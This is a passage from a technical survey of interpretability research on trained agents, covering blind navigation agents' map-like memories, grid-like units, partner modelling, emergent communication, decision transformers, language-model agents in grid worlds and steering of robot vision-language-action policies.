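Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, did both with agents that cannot see, hear or touch anything. The agents move through 3D scans of real buildings towards a goal, given as coordinates relative to the start. At each step, an agent can go forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. Its only sensor measures its own motion, which the simulator adds up into a position and heading. The agent therefore always has its own location and the goal's, but it gets no information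 about a wall until it runs into one.

The network is a three-layer LSTM with no map-like parts, and the reward depends only on approaching and reaching the goal. After about two billion training steps, the researchers tested the agents on 1,008 episodes in 18 new buildings. Besides the success rate, they measured success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{d_i}{\max(d_i,\, l_i)}$$

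$S_i$ is 1 if the agent stops within 20 centimetres of the goal and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is the length of the shortest path, and $l_i$ is the distance the agent travelled. An agent that walks 16 metres to a goal 10 metres away scores 62.5%. (The paper's appendix prints min instead of max, which would give every successful episode full marks.)

| Agent | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
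| Wall-following rule with an oracle | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

Under the wall-following rule, an agent heads straight for the goal until it hits a wall, then follows the wall in the direction the oracle gives. The agent with a camera comes from an earlier study with a larger training set.

The blind agents also spend most of an episode near walls, although the reward favours short routes. Bumping into things is their only way to learn the layout of an unfamiliar building. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single building, with the same coordinates in every episode, it memorised the shortest routes and did not follow walls, but it failed every episode in new buildings.

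### What the memory holds

The agents have no collision sensor, but an agent that tries to move forward and stays where it is has evidently hit something. A linear probe on the LSTM's memory identified collisions with 98% accuracy, and a probe limited to 10 of the 3,072 activations reached 96%. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing, which is a weak baseline because always giving the more common answer could do better. A probe on an untrained network might also do better, since the network might preserve the difference between two successive positions. The researchers did not silence the 10 activations to test whether the agents stopped following walls.

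The evidence that the agents use older information is stronger. The researchers rebuilt the memory at each step from only the last $k$ observations. With $k = 1$, the agents almost never reached the goal, and their performance kept improving until $k$ was about 1,000, a span in which they travelled 89 metres on average. This figure may overstate how much memory the task requires, because the agents had not trained with a shortened memory. Agents trained with a fixed memory limit did better than those whose memory was shortened only after training. But even with a limit of 256 steps, the longest that was practical to train, they did not match an agent with unlimited memory.

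Wijmans and colleagues gave one agent's memory to a second agent to find out what the memory is useful for. The first agent travelled from a start to a goal. The second, which had the same architecture but its own weights, then began at the same start with the first agent's final memory instead of an empty one, and had to reach the same goal. The researchers compare the procedure to a 1973 study in which Emil Menzel carried a chimpanzee around a field to show it hidden food. Once released, the chimpanzee took shortcuts between the hiding places instead of retracing the route.

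The second agent had an SPL of 85.0%, compared with the first agent's 62.9%, but not all of this gain comes from the memory. Wijmans and colleagues left out the episodes that the first agent had failed, which by itself would raise 62.9% to about 66%. They also trained second agents with an empty memory, and others with the memory of an untrained network that they had led along the first agent's path. Second agents given the trained memory scored 13 points higher in SPL and 4 points higher in success than both controls, which is the better measure of the memory's contribution. The memory helped just as much when the second agent had to go from the goal back to the start, which a stored list of moves would not easily explain.

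The first agent's memory leaves out some information about its detours. In 62% of 216 hand-labelled episodes, the agent made at least one excursion, a detour that roughly formed a loop. Excursions lasted 101 steps on average. A decoder used to recover the agent's past positions from its memory did worse on excursions than on the rest of the route. The second agent also tended to skip them. On a measure of how much of the excursions it cut out, it scored 0.52 with the trained memory and 0.21 with an empty one.

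Decoding the blind agent's future positions worked about 10 steps ahead but was no better than chance at long range. The Sokoban agent plans much further ahead, but it sees the whole board, whereas the blind agent cannot plan a route around walls it has not yet hit.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the memory, limited to places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored it by intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true plans overlap divided by the total area they cover together. The average score was 32.5% with the trained memory and 12.5% with the untrained one. Some of the detail must come from the decoder's training on other buildings. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

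For agents with a depth camera, the comparison was inconclusive. The untrained memory did slightly better on intersection over union (42.9% against 40.1%), while the trained memory did better on accuracy averaged over free and blocked space (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suggest that a network builds a map only if the task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see the next doorway needs a map less.

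These experiments show that the blind agent's memory contains a usable record of the building. They are weaker evidence that the first agent uses this record as a map, because the second agent and the decoder were each trained to read it. One could test this by editing the hidden state until the decoder's output shows a wall across an open passage, then checking whether the first agent goes around it. Mini and colleagues made a similar edit when they wrote a false cheese location into the maze-solving network.

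### Grid-like units

Wijmans and colleagues leave open how the LSTM stores the layout, including whether it uses anything like grid cells. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex of mammals that each fire at many points, arranged in a triangular lattice across the floor. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire at only one or a few locations. According to a common theory, grid cells support path integration, in which an animal works out its position by adding up its own movements. The blind agents had little need for path integration because the simulator added up their movements for them.

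A team at DeepMind had found grid-like units in a network that did have to path integrate (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018, *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*). The team used supervised learning, without a reward, to train an LSTM on simulated walks in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. The network received its velocity at each step and had to output the activity of simulated place cells and of head-direction cells, which signal the way an animal is facing. In a layer of 512 units between the LSTM and the output, 129 units (25.2%) had significantly hexagonal maps of activity. The average over 100 repetitions was 23%. No such units appeared without regularization such as dropout, which silenced a random half of the layer at every step.

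Banino and colleagues then built this network into a reinforcement learning agent. A second LSTM chose the actions, using the layer's current activity and a copy of its activity from the last time the agent reached the goal. In theory, comparing the two gives the direction to the goal. On a straight track, for example, the activity of one group of cells might repeat every 3 metres and that of another every 5. Dividing the agent's position by 3 and by 5 gives the remainders that the two groups represent. An agent at 7 metres has remainders of 1 and 2, and a goal at 12 metres has remainders of 0 and 2. The displacement must therefore leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 5. The shortest one that fits is 5 metres forward.

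When Banino and colleagues replaced the stored goal activity with activity from another location, the agent went straight there and circled the spot. This shows that the agent steers by the stored activity, but that activity came from all the units in the layer, not just the grid-like ones. The team therefore silenced the most grid-like units in the goal signal, which hurt performance more than silencing units that were not grid-like. Few studies of memory offer such causal evidence that an agent uses a representation.

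### Where the grids come from

Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like units emerge in "a generic network trained to path integrate". Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), after training more than 11,000 networks on the task. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units, even though a network counted as having them if a single unit exceeded the threshold.

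What mattered was the form in which a network had to report its position. Networks trained to output plain coordinates did not develop grids. Neither did networks in the standard design whose outputs were simple bumps of activity, each centred on one location. Grids appeared when every bump had a ring of negative values around it, as in a difference of two Gaussians:

$$P_c(x) = \alpha_E\, e^{-\lVert x-c\rVert^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-\lVert x-c\rVert^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

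Here $c$ is the centre of the bump and $\sigma_I$ is larger than $\sigma_E$. With $\alpha_E = 1$, $\alpha_I = 0.5$, $\sigma_E = 12$ cm and $\sigma_I = 24$ cm, the target is 0.5 at the centre and about −0.17 at 24 cm from it. Real place cells do not have this ring of negative values around the centre.

Even this formula rarely produced grids. Several papers reported setting both amplitudes to 1, which would make the target zero at its own centre, and Schaeffer and colleagues found no grids with that setting. The code for those papers instead used a difference of softmaxes, which divides each bump by its total over all the outputs and so makes the wider bump lower. With that target, the networks developed grids, but nearly always with a single spacing, whereas animals have several groups of grid cells with different spacings. The networks' spacing depended on the width of the bumps.

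*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, explains why the target matters. A bump with a negative ring consists mostly of waves of one length, running in all directions. Three such waves at 60 degrees to each other add up to a hexagonal lattice, and the theory predicts that units will settle on this pattern if their activity cannot go below zero. The theory's defenders replied to Schaeffer and colleagues that the theory had already predicted their results, since hexagonal units appear when, and only when, the targets meet its conditions. They also released code in which simple bumps produced a lattice, although it was square rather than hexagonal.

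Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, found that this code used a design similar to DeepMind's, with 50% dropout. When they reduced the dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the optimizer, the lattice disappeared, but the network tracked its position as well as before. Preventing negative activity also raised the scores for square patterns more than for hexagonal ones, which the theory does not predict. Grids can also develop without path integration, in a simple autoencoder that receives no velocities, if it learns to reproduce the special targets.

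Both sides accept that the targets matter, so the open question is what path integration adds. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theories, an efficient code for position is enough to produce hexagonal patterns, but their axes point in different directions. If the network must also path integrate, the axes align, as they do within a group of real grid cells. But the review notes that no trained network has reproduced the mechanism neuroscientists expect, in which some grid cells also respond to the direction of movement.

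The dispute is about why the grid-like units arise, so it does not undermine Banino and colleagues' silencing experiment. It does weaken any inference from their agent to others. That agent's grid-like units came from supervised targets and heavy dropout, not from reward, so there is no reason to expect them in an agent such as the blind navigator.

### A partner's abilities

An agent can usually observe another agent's position, but it has to infer the other's abilities from its behavior over time. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, studied this in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible. One job is to put ingredients in the pot and the other is to serve the soup. The partners are fixed networks that differ in how many steps they must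 wait between actions in each job. The agent under study is a small recurrent network that can also tell its partner which job to do, and its reward depends only on the soups delivered.

The researchers trained the agent with many partners and tested it with waiting times that only partly overlapped with those in training. It delivered more soups than both an agent without memory and a recurrent agent trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at.

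They then trained linear probes to predict a partner's speed at each job from the agent's average hidden state. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, as expected, since the agent had not yet seen its partner act. Their accuracy rose as the episode went on, though it rose much less for an agent that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign jobs. The probes predicted partners' speeds less accurately from that agent's hidden state than from the hidden state of the agent trained with only one partner.

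Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that an agent models its partner when it can influence what the partner does, but their comparison may be confounded. An agent that assigns jobs well sends fast servers to serve, so a probe that detects only the current assignment could predict the partner's speed from it. Comparing probes at moments when partners of different speeds have the same assignment would remove this confound. The researchers also tested the probes on new episodes but not on new partners, because they divided their data by random seed.

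A second experiment showed that the agent can revise its assignments. Halfway through an episode, the researchers replaced a partner who was faster at handling ingredients with one who was faster at serving. Soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent assigned the new partner mostly to serving. The agent's hidden states also came to resemble those from episodes where the partner was faster at serving from the start. Half of the agent's training episodes could include such a switch.

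The third experiment complicates the conclusion about influence. The agent could perceive only its own square of the kitchen, and its partners prepared ingredients with varying amounts of random error. Agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory. The partners had only one job, so the agent had no tasks to assign them, yet experience with different partners still helped. A partner's ability can also matter because it changes what the agent itself should do. For example, the agent may need to fetch ingredients when its partner keeps failing to bring them.

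Neither the probes nor the scores show that the agent uses its record of the partner when it assigns jobs. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose transplanting hidden states between episodes as future work. The most informative version would start the agent with a hidden state from an episode with a slow server and pair it with a fast one. If that memory guides the assignments, the agent should at first send the fast server to fetch ingredients.

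### Signals that agents invent

Some agents can also send each other messages. The designers supply a set of symbols without meanings, and the agents develop a use for them because cooperation earns more reward. In a common test, a sender sees two pictures, one of them marked as the target, and sends a symbol. A receiver sees the same pictures without the mark and must pick the target. Success on pictures of dogs and cars is not enough to conclude that the agents have words for "dog" and "car".

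Bouchacourt and Baroni showed in 2018 that this does not follow. They measured how similar each agent's internal representations were for every pair of pictures, then compared these similarities between the two agents and with those of the original image features. During training, the agents' representations came to match each other closely but lost much of the information about which kinds of object the pictures showed. Agents trained on photographs could even communicate about images of random noise, which contain no objects to name. The agents probably used their symbols for low-level properties, such as which image was brighter in some respect. Their scores on ordinary pictures could not have revealed this, because pictures of dogs and cars differ in such properties too.

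Messages can also carry information that the receiving agent doesn't use. In 2019, Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent sends a message and then chooses a move, and the payoff depends on both moves. In some of these games, an agent's message predicted its own next move, so the agents appeared to be announcing their intentions, but the messages had no effect on the other agent. Lowe and colleagues traced the correlation to the sender's network, which used the same internal features to produce both the message and the move.

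They therefore distinguish positive signalling, where a message carries information about the sender's observation or action, from positive listening, where it changes what the receiver does. To measure listening, an experimenter keeps the situation fixed, substitutes each possible message $m$ and records the receiver's probability for each action $a$. The mutual information between the two is

$$I(m;a) = \sum_m p(m) \sum_a p(a|m)\,\log_2\frac{p(a|m)}{p(a)}$$

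Suppose the sender uses two messages equally often. If the receiver goes left 90% of the time after one and 10% after the other, the mutual information between the message and the receiver's action is about 0.53 bits. If the receiver goes left half the time after either message, the mutual information is zero, however well the message predicts the sender's own move. Substituting messages works like activation patching, except that it replaces the message sent between two networks instead of an activation inside one.

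Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for applying such methods to already trained groups of agents rather than redesigning the agents to be interpretable. They think interpretable designs scale poorly and may miss behaviour that emerges from interaction. To study signals that agents invent, they suggest comparing the agents' internal representations to find messages with similar uses, then intervening to see how a receiver derives meaning from them. They also propose using activations to group agents by role, and steering a swarm with vectors like those Mini and colleagues added to the maze-solving network.

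The paper proposes a research programme but reports no experiments, and it acknowledges that there is no ground truth for checking an explanation. Groups of agents also make interventions harder to interpret. If a researcher edits the sender's activations and the receiver changes course, the receiver may be responding to a different message or to a different movement by the sender. The researcher can separate the two by replacing only the message and leaving the sender's movements unchanged.

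## Decision transformers and language-model agents in grid worlds

Most of the agents described so far learned by acting and receiving reward. An agent can also learn from recordings by predicting what another agent did next. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) treated reinforcement learning as this kind of prediction, just as language models learn by predicting the next word in a text.

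A decision transformer reads three tokens for each step of an episode: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The return-to-go is the return from that step onward, usually without discounting. The mouse in the first example earned 0, 2 and 10 in its three steps, so its returns-to-go are 12, 12 and 10. If it went right, right and up, the recorded episode becomes

$$(12,\ s_1,\ \text{right},\quad 12,\ s_2,\ \text{right},\quad 10,\ s_3,\ \text{up})$$

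At each state token, the network predicts the next action from the tokens up to that point. During training, the returns come from the recordings, but when the trained network acts, the user chooses the first return. If the user asks for 12 and the mouse eats the crumb worth 2, the program subtracts 2, so the next return token is 10. The introduction *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the desired return to a command.

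Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network trained only on random walks through a graph. When they asked for the highest possible return, it produced shortest paths. On simulated robots, however, the decision transformer did about as well as networks that imitated the best-scoring part of the recordings, so selective imitation may account for much of its skill.

Changing the desired return can change the agent's behaviour without changing the state, so interpretability researchers can run the network on the same board with a high return and a low one, and look for the activations that differ. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) says that one network ideally contains a family of policies, one for each return. The desired return specifies how well the agent should do but not what it should pursue, since different goals can earn the same return.

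### A network with one layer

In 2023, Joseph Bloom tried to explain a very small decision transformer in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The agent has to reach a green square without hitting walls or randomly moving obstacles. Reaching the square gives a reward of up to 1, and a collision gives −1. The transformer learned from recordings of an agent trained on reward. It had one layer with two attention heads and an MLP, and its only inputs were the current return and state.

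With a target return of 0.9, the agent usually reached the green square. With a target of 0, it avoided everything until time ran out, and with −1, it avoided the green square and hit obstacles. It was poorly calibrated for targets between these values.

Bloom removed the usual normalisation, so the action scores were close to a sum of contributions from the network's parts. He measured how much each part raised the score for moving forward relative to turning right. The game gives each object and each colour a number. The state token's direct contribution included 0.27 times the number of the object in the square in front of the agent, minus 0.742 times the number of its colour.

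| Square in front | Object number | Colour number | Contribution to moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Green square | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This rule detects walls well but hardly responds to obstacles. Because the network chooses its action from the state token, the return can affect the choice only through the attention heads and the MLP after them. Bloom ablated each part in turn to find what it prevented:

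| Part removed | Situation | Return | Probability of moving forward, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | Green square ahead, approached from above | −1 | 0% → 48% |
| Head 1 | Obstacle ahead | 0.9 | 0% → 90% |
| MLP | Green square ahead, approached from the left | −1 | 0% → 88% |

The weights partly explain head 1. When the square ahead is empty, the head can attend to the return token, which raises the score for moving forward. When the square is occupied, the head attends to the state token instead, which lowers that score.

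These are individual examples, and Bloom did not consider them rigorous evidence. He could not explain why the agent tended to circle the grid clockwise or why distant squares influenced its choice. He also designed the network to be easy to analyse, so his success is weak evidence that larger networks can be analysed the same way.

### An instruction and two decoys

For *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Bloom trained a three-layer network, MemoryDT, on a memory task. The agent starts beside a key or a ball and walks down a corridor to a junction with a key on one side and a ball on the other. It earns a reward for choosing the object that matches the first one. MemoryDT was trained on 24,000 recorded episodes from a recurrent agent that had itself been trained on reward. In two thirds of the episodes, the recurrent agent's actions were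 much more random than usual.

MemoryDT went to the matching object when conditioned on a return of 0.9 and to the other object when conditioned on a return of 0. In one of the four possible layouts, however, a return of 0.9 left it uncertain at the junction, and it turned around to view the first object again. With a return of 0 in the same place, it turned towards the non-matching object 88% of the time, so it apparently already had the information it went back for. Bloom could not explain why it turned back.

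Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, studied how MemoryDT represents the first object, which they call the instruction. The model's state token is a sum of learned vectors, one for each fact, such as "key at column 2, row 6". As the agent moves, the instruction appears at different positions in its view. They compared the vectors for keys and balls at these positions and found one direction that separated keys from balls at all of them.

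If the network adds up evidence along this direction, two decoy balls should outweigh one real key. Bloom and Bailey tested this by adding two decoys to the agent's first view, at points where the instruction would appear if the agent were standing elsewhere. In most cases, the decoys shifted the agent's preference between left and right by 80% to 90% as much as swapping the real object did. Editing the direction itself had a very similar effect. The decoys also worked on a second, slightly different network trained on the same recordings.

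This is good causal evidence, because Bloom and Bailey used the vectors to predict which unfamiliar inputs would mislead the network. But the direction is in the network's input vectors, before any attention takes place. To choose a turn, the network must combine the instruction with the positions of the two objects at the junction, so changing either should reverse the turn. Reversing the instruction direction usually had this effect, but it failed for one arrangement when the return was high. Bloom and Bailey did not identify the circuit that combines the instruction with the positions.

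### What followed

Little work has followed these analyses. Papers on decision transformers from 2025 and 2026 are mostly about performance, and no new circuit analysis of one seems to have appeared. Some earlier papers plot attention, but these plots don't show what the network does with the information. *Multi-Objective Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a standard decision transformer spreads its attention evenly over its tokens in a simulated walking task. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (Moodley, Thambi and colleagues, 2024) splits simultaneous actions into separate tokens, which shows how much attention each one receives.

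In the closest recent study, *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) used a three-layer transformer without a return token. They gave it a record of exploration in an unfamiliar maze and trained it to output the best action from a given square. In new 5-by-5 grids, it did nearly as well as possible after a single reward had appeared in the record. In more than 60% of tests, it took shortcuts that were not in the record, compared with 2% for a chance policy. Fang and Rajan conclude that the transformer stores intermediate results in the record's tokens and retrieves them when it chooses an action, a method that is neither standard model-free nor standard model-based reinforcement learning.

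### A language model in a maze

A language model can also act as an agent if a program describes the state to it in text and carries out the action it writes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in MiniGrid. The model receives the whole grid as text, reasons in writing and chooses one of four moves. The grids range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floor to dense mazes.

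The model's moves became less accurate in larger and denser grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of episodes, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games.

A model may make a bad move because it represents the grid incorrectly, even if it is trying to reach the goal. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. For each pair of coordinates, the probe predicts whether the square contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A nonlinear probe was about 70% accurate, and a linear probe only 39.1% on 11-by-11 grids. The reconstructed maps placed the agent and the goal less than two squares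 from their true positions on average, but showed walls poorly. After the model had reasoned, the nonlinear probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

They then calculated the best moves on each decoded map. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% were optimal on the true grid, so the decoded maps predicted the model's moves slightly worse than the true grid did. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, and Arghal and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the failures to the model's inaccurate beliefs about the grid. But any inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look optimal, so the 57.9% should be compared with the figure for maps that contain random errors of the same size.

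The decoded maps scored higher than the true grid when Arghal and colleagues allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal. They take this as a sign that the model acts on uncertain beliefs. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal, which would raise the score even if the extra positions were unrelated to the model's beliefs.

They also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves at once, so that it could not build later moves on its own earlier guesses. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of episodes, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because agents often move several squares in a straight line, so a decoder that repeated its first prediction might also do well.

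There is little evidence that the model uses these maps. In preliminary patching experiments, changing one layer at the tokens that the probes read had no effect. Patching had an effect only when applied to all layers at once, and only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the last token before the action.

### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, proposed a measure of how far an agent's action departs from its own beliefs and preferences. They tested gpt-oss-20b on a single 9-by-9 grid, where the model has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and collected 3,194 decisions over 200 episodes.

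Probes estimate the probability $\hat q(s)$ of each state from the activations: where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. A second model, $g$, estimates how much the agent values each state. It comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's choices to values that would explain them. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, the belief-action gap is

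$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Suppose the probe gives an 80% chance that the key is to the agent's left and a 20% chance that it is to the right. A step towards the key is worth 1 and a step away is worth 0. Going left has an expected value of 0.8 and going right 0.2, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.6. Okcu and colleagues separately measure what the agent would gain by knowing the true state. Here that gain is 0.2, because an agent that knew where the key was could always get 1 instead of an expected 0.8. The gap and this gain add up to the total expected loss.

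They compared actions that the model chose after reasoning with actions that they made it choose immediately.

| Quantity | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after | States new to the probes, before | States new to the probes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

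Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs, even though the beliefs become less precise. On states new to the probes, the probe's accuracy for the agent's exact position fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. But less precise beliefs can shrink the gap by themselves. If the probe in the example gave each side 50%, going right would have no gap, and all of the loss would count as the value of knowing the state. The total loss hardly changed on the states new to the probes.

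The estimated values are also unreliable. They predicted 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among four moves would give 25%. A large gap before reasoning may therefore mean that $g$ describes the model's preferences badly rather than that the model acts against them.

Other experiments provide more direct evidence that the model can have information without acting on it. In three examples, it walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. They checked six of its reported beliefs at 682 changes of preferred move, and at least one report switched between right and wrong in only 14 cases.

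The written reasoning strongly affected which move the model chose. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from a second, the model gave 60% to 67% probability to the second decision's move and 13% to 17% to the first's. Adding a steering vector to the activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing all the activations at those tokens in one layer produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

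Steering may have had a weak effect because Okcu and colleagues chose these tokens for how well their activations predicted how decided the model was, rather than which move it preferred. The model could also still access its earlier conclusion in the rest of the reasoning.

### From prediction to reward

Findings about a decision transformer may not apply to the agent that generated its training data. MemoryDT has to imitate both careful and erratic play, so it may infer which kind of episode it is continuing. An agent trained on reward does not need to do this, and it has no input for the desired return, so it may have no counterpart to circuits that respond to the return token. Both agents are more likely to have a representation of the instruction, because neither can solve the memory task reliably without one. Bloom planned to compare MemoryDT's choices with those of the original recurrent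 agent, but matching choices would not show that the two networks compute them in the same way.

Training on prediction and training on reward also overlap. AlphaZero's policy head learns to predict the choices of a search, and Leela's developers trained its network on recorded searches. For a fairer comparison, researchers could train a small transformer on reward, record its episodes and train another with the same architecture to imitate them. If Bloom and Bailey's decoys worked on both models, the instruction feature would probably depend more on the task than on the training method.

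Neither language-model study trained gpt-oss-20b to solve these mazes. The model uses skills and associations from its earlier training, as its tendency to move toward useless keys suggests. Its written reasoning also serves as a memory that the maze-solving mouse and the Sokoban agent lack. A weak result from editing its activations is therefore poor evidence that similar edits would fail in an agent that has to keep its plans in its hidden state.

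## Robot control policies

The language model in the grid worlds chose from four moves. A robot arm's action is a list of real numbers, such as how far to move the hand along three axes, how far to turn it around each of them, and how wide to open the gripper. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) studies an arm that takes 20 such actions a second. At this rate, if every action goes 1 millimetre too far to the left, the hand is 4 centimetres off after two seconds unless the policy corrects the error. A policy trained on recorded demonstrations may fail to make this correction, because the drift takes the arm to positions that the demonstrations never covered.

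Experiments are also harder to interpret. In chess, researchers can measure how an edit to the network changes a move's probability with a single forward pass. An edit to a robot policy changes where the arm goes and therefore what the camera sees next, so researchers have to run whole episodes to measure its effect. If they record only the success rate, they learn little about how the movement changed.

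ACT is an 80-million-parameter policy that controls a two-armed robot and takes no instructions. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used it as a comparison for larger models. When they masked one part of the workspace, ACT's success rate fell from 100% to 10% at handing a cube from one arm to the other, and from 78% to 20% at an insertion task. Like smudging an Atari frame, masking shows that the policy depends on that region but not what it computes from it. They also copied activations from one task into the other, but ACT's actions stayed the same, so this test reveals little. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are much larger, have been studied in more detail.

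### From image and instruction to movement

*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) describes how most VLAs process their inputs. A vision encoder turns patches of the camera image into vectors, and the words of the instruction become vectors of the same length. Many models add the robot's state, such as its joint positions. All these vectors pass through the layers of a pretrained vision-language model.

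The last stage differs between models. The seven-billion-parameter OpenVLA writes each action as seven tokens, each selecting one of 256 intervals on a scale. If the scale for sideways movement ran from −8 to 8 centimetres, each interval would be 0.6 millimetres wide. π0.5 instead has a second network, the action expert, which reads from every layer of the vision-language model. It refines random noise over several passes into a chunk, a short sequence of real-valued actions.

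Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, as decision transformers do. They are agents because they observe, act and succeed or fail over many steps, but most were not trained with rewards. Findings about VLAs are therefore weak evidence about what reinforcement learning produces.

Many of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

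### Neurons named by the words they favour

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for the language model's concepts inside a VLA. The output of a feed-forward step is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its value vector. As with the logit lens, one can pass a value vector straight to the output layer and see which tokens score highest. For one vector in PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, these tokens include "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

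Häon and colleagues sampled ten value vectors from each layer and looked for a common pattern in at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. They found patterns about as often in π0 as in PaliGemma, so training on robot data left most of this organisation intact. Action tokens appeared in every layer and were most common in the last.

To test whether these concepts affect movement, the researchers chose clusters of 10 or 20 neurons whose tokens suggested "fast" or "slow" and fixed their activations at a constant value. In OpenVLA on the Long suite, the hand moved 27.73% further on average with the fast neurons than with the slow ones. Because this compares the two clusters with each other, the difference could come from "fast" speeding the arm up, "slow" holding it back, or both. The effect sizes ranged from −0.091 to 1.419 standard deviations, so in at least one setting the difference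 was negligible and slightly in the wrong direction. Fixing the "up" neurons in the late layers alone worked about as well as fixing them in all layers, but fixing them in the early layers had much less effect.

The robot experiments suggest that steering can slow a robot more easily than speed it up. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, on demonstrations that varied in height and speed but were not labelled for either. Steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths over ten runs, and steering the "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements, but steering the "high" or "fast" neurons gave results similar to the unsteered policy. Steering random neurons had little effect, which makes it less likely that the "low" and "slow" results came from disrupting the network. In the speed test, however, the robot carried out only the unsteered actions,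 while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done at each moment. The test therefore measured individual proposed actions, not any errors that would have accumulated if the robot had carried them out.

### Replaying one task in another scene

Grant and colleagues used a much larger intervention to ask what determines a VLA's movements. They recorded a policy's activations during task A, then ran the policy on task B, with B's scene and instruction, and overwrote its activations with the recording at every step. To decide which task the resulting action $a_t$ resembled, they compared directions of movement:

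$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B)$$

If the similarity to A's action is 0.9 and the similarity to B's is 0.3, $\Delta_t$ is 0.6 and the step counts for A. The override rate is the share of steps that count for A, excluding near-ties ($\Delta_t$ between −0.05 and 0.05).

| Model | Override rate | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (continuous actions) | 96.4% | 5.0% |
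| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0.0% |

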